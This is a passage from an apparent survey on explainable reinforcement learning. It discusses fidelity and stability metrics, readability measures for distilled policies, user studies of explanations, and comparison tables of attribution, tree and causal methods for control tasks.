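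$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\big]$$

where f is the policy's output, x is the original state and x′ is the noisy one. Both tests are then repeated on the lowest-scoring inputs, which should matter little, and the results combine all values of k.

The two tests ranked the methods differently. On a lunar lander with eight inputs, LIME came fifth of seven in the masking test and first in the noise test. This is probably because LIME fits the policy's response near the current state, and small noise stays near that state, while setting an input to zero can move far from it. The disturbance should therefore match the question, with small noise used to study sensor accuracy and large changes used to study sensor failure.

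In the game Flappy Bird, which has 12 inputs, masking the highest-scoring inputs changed fewer decisions than masking the lowest-scoring ones for six of the seven methods. A random ranking would on average give equal results. Xiong and colleagues point out that the data are unbalanced, because the bird does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. Setting the masked inputs to zero may also have created states that never occur in the game.

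The comparison slightly favours methods whose scores can be negative. For these, the researchers ranked the inputs both with and without the sign and kept the better result, while methods with only positive scores had one ranking.

All six environments have discrete actions. The largest is a basketball game with 520 inputs and 52 actions. The noise formula works unchanged for continuous torques, but the masking test must measure how much each torque changes relative to its usual variation. A stronger test is to corrupt one sensor reading throughout an episode and measure the return. The robot itself stays in a physically possible state, even though the policy receives a false reading.

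The same approach works for critical moments. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues describe replacing the critical steps, which should reduce performance substantially, and then replacing the non-critical steps, which should hardly affect performance. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen steps provides the baseline that the StateMask attacks lacked.

### Small changes to the state

If two nearly identical states lead to the same torque but very different explanations, at least one of the explanations is doubtful. Xiong and colleagues measure this with

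$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert (x - x')/x \rVert,\ \epsilon\big)}$$

where e_x is the list of scores in state x, x′ is a nearby state, and ε prevents division by zero. A value of 10 means that a 1% change in the state can change the scores by 10%. For a pole on a cart, the values ranged from 13.7 for integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a reference state and the current one, to 54.7 for a method that blurs the inputs.

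This formula, like the relative distance between insulin doses, works poorly for running robots because their angles and speeds pass through zero in every stride. Dividing by each quantity's usual variation would help here too.

An explanation that never changes gets a perfect stability score, so stability is weak evidence of a good explanation without the earlier tests. Some explanations should also change abruptly, such as when a car switches from accelerating to braking, because the reasons for its action change. Instability in an explanation is therefore most suspicious where the policy's action stays almost the same.

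### Forty thousand distilled policies

Testing readability on people is slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues proposed two measures that a computer can calculate instead. The time needed to compute one action represents the effort of working through a decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can differ widely. For example, the ship-docking trees are quick to apply but long to read.

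Before measuring, they rewrite each policy as plain Python code that runs one operation at a time, with no loops or matrix operations. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same values even when one had far more parameters than another.

They then trained 15 kinds of simple policies to imitate existing neural networks, including linear formulas, ordinary and oblique decision trees, and very small networks. This produced roughly 40,000 policies, of which 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as the pendulum, 5,000 for simulated robots (the swimmer, the hopper, a two-legged walker and the half-cheetah), and 400 for Atari games with object positions as inputs.

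The study compared DAgger with behaviour cloning, which uses only states the original policy visits, and with Q-DAgger, which is DAgger with VIPER's weights. DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on the classic tasks and the robots. Q-DAgger did best on the Atari games, but Kohler and colleagues didn't run it on the robots because it doesn't work with the continuous-action experts they used there. The largest study of distilled robot policies therefore provides no evidence on whether VIPER's weights help when the actions are torques.

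Even with DAgger, the surrogates for robot tasks fell short of the original policies on average, while those for classic control almost always matched them. The average includes linear formulas and trees with only four nodes, so it understates what the better surrogates can do. For each task, the researchers also ran the best policy of each type for 100 new episodes, so that a lucky result would not decide the comparison. Some fairly readable policies reached a return of 3,000 on the half-cheetah task, which the researchers counted as solving it. But the network that Yasui and colleagues studied earned more than 9,600, so a surrogate could meet that standard with less than a third of a strong policy's return.

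Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict the readability measures from properties of the task. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the model's feature importance for computing time and 36% for program size, while the number of actions accounted for 1.4% and 2.0%. The tasks had between 2 and 452 inputs but only between 1 and 18 actions or action dimensions, so these results don't show that additional torques don't make a policy harder to read.

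### Whether these measures track human understanding

Kohler and colleagues didn't test their measures on people, but they show that the measures agree with earlier user studies, which found that trees are easier to understand than formulas and that models of different sizes differ in readability. A person can compare −0.37 with 0.02 at a glance but may need paper to multiply them, while a computer takes about as long to do either. Renaming "hip angle" to "x7" would also make a rule much harder to interpret but barely change either measure.

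*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant study with people for continuous actions. The researchers asked 34 people to calculate the commands of a simulated car from a decision tree with linear formulas in its leaves, from the same kind of tree written out as text, and from a neural network. In the motorway task, the car had 19 inputs and two continuous commands. Participants were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and faster with either the tree or the text than with the network. Neither seeing a picture of the traffic nor practice helped.

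This supports using computing effort to rank trees ahead of neural networks, at least for trees small enough to work through by hand. But a person can calculate a command correctly without knowing what it is for.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. The agents' goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life. Each of the 100 participants saw four types of explanation, with four examples of each, and had to identify the agent's goal every time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

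| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the videos beat guessing for every goal. The reward forecasts worked mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

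The next-action result matters most for the readability measures, because working through a policy by hand can tell people only what the agent will do next. Participants knew this exactly and still did little better than chance, yet they rated their understanding almost as highly as with the videos. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

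In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that studies should measure what people can do with an explanation, since ratings only capture their opinions. The Ms. Pac-Man results strongly support this. Such evidence is still scarce. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study.

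Ms. Pac-Man has discrete actions, so the percentages may not carry over to robots. A single set of six torques would probably reveal even less about a half-cheetah's goal than one joystick move reveals about Ms. Pac-Man's. A similar study could train separate half-cheetahs to run fast, save energy or keep the body level, and ask people to identify each one's goal.

When a study asks people to predict what a single robot will do, it should ask about visible events, because people can't guess exact values such as a torque of 0.43. *xSRL* (2024), for example, asked participants whether an agent would reach its goal safely. Studies also need a control group. Singh and colleagues randomly assigned 33 of their 70 participants to receive no explanation. In robot studies, the control group should see ordinary video, because video did well in Ms. Pac-Man.

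### Comparisons on the same task

The best way to compare methods is to run them on the same continuous task. Paleja and colleagues did this for several kinds of decision tree. The table gives the returns on three of their six tasks, with the number of leaves in brackets.

| | Balancing a pole | Lunar lander | Keeping a car in its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree trained by behaviour cloning | 155 (256) | −286 (256) | −359 (256) |
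| Tree trained with DAgger | 777 (32) | 185 (32) | 395 (16) |
| Tree trained directly, constant leaves | 984 (32) | 192 (32) | 374 (16) |
| Tree trained directly, linear leaves | 1,000 (2) | 301 (8) | 477 (16) |
| Original neural network | 1,000 | 299 | 478 |

DAgger produced much better trees than behaviour cloning, with at most an eighth as many leaves. The trees with linear leaves matched the network, but they were trained directly with reinforcement learning, so they don't explain the network's decisions. The comparison didn't include DAgger trees with linear leaves, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from imitation and how much from the constant leaves.

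Like the Kohler study and *XRL-Bench*, this comparison covers only one family of methods, so it can't show whether an engineer would learn more from a tree, a set of attribution scores or an alternative action sequence. Researchers could test this by planting a fault in a continuous controller, such as a sensor reading with its sign flipped, and measuring how often people find it with each type of explanation.

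Xiong and colleagues report a real case of this kind from a fighting game with discrete actions. Computer-controlled players kept repeating a basic attack instead of following it with a special move. SHAP scores showed that the main reason was an input that marked the special move as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error, and the players learned the combination after it was fixed. This is good evidence that attribution can help with debugging, although it doesn't show that another method would have been slower.

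The next table compares methods from every family. An asterisk means the method was compared with a competing one on the same task. The rows come from different tasks, policies and computers, so their sizes, compute use and results can't be ranked against each other.

| Method | Largest or hardest test | What it needs | Reported data or computation | Length of output | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
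| CAPS | 8 inputs, short list of moves | Value function, verbal descriptions | Under 500 recorded steps | One labelled graph | People's predictions* |
| Transition graph (Davoodi and Komeili) | 24 inputs, continuous actions left out of the graph | Log | 600,000 recorded interactions | 150,000 nodes, or one linear model per moment | Examples |
| SHAP on a robot arm | 8 inputs, 4 continuous outputs | Recorded states; an expert's causal order for one version | Repeated network runs for each state | 32 scores per decision | Three moments* |
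| FastSVERL | 36 inputs, discrete actions | Visited states | About 2 million training steps | 36 scores per action | Exact values, but only with 8 inputs |
| VIPER (as Q-DAgger) | 180 inputs, 18 moves | Simulator, Q-function | 100,000 labelled states | Under 1,000 nodes in the original tests | Return* |
| Ship-docking trees | 9 inputs, 5 continuous commands | Simulator; an expert's order of splits for the best trees | Real-time explanations | 100 to 681 leaves | Action error, collisions |
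| ORCAID | 17 inputs, 6 torques | Simulator | 30 minutes of fitting | 3,215 numbers | Return*, language-model judges* |
| StateMask | 380 inputs, 17 commands | Simulator | 20 million steps | One score per time step | Attacks on the chosen steps* |
| STACHE | 500 discrete states | Access to the policy | At most 500 queries | Nearest altered states | Exact search |
| Counterfactual sequences (Dong, Zhang and Feng) | Lander with 2 continuous commands | Simulator that can restart from a recorded state | Training a new policy | 20 altered actions | Higher return in short segments* |
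| Causal world model (Yu and colleagues) | 7 state variables, 2 continuous commands | Log with varied actions | 150,000 recorded steps | Four-step chain | Known causes in an artificial system* |
| CausalXRL | 14 features, discrete actions | Log, expert features | 0.5 seconds | One graph | Action prediction*, eight players* |
| Causal reduction (Kekić and colleagues) | Arm with 8 continuous muscle commands | Simulator | 3,400 processor hours | Heat maps for each variable | Positions of 400 missed balls |

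Even the figures for resource use measure different things. StateMask's 20 million steps are routine in a fast simulator but would take more than 11 days on a real robot with 0.05-second steps. CausalXRL's half second excludes the time an expert spends choosing the features, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that suitable features may not be available.
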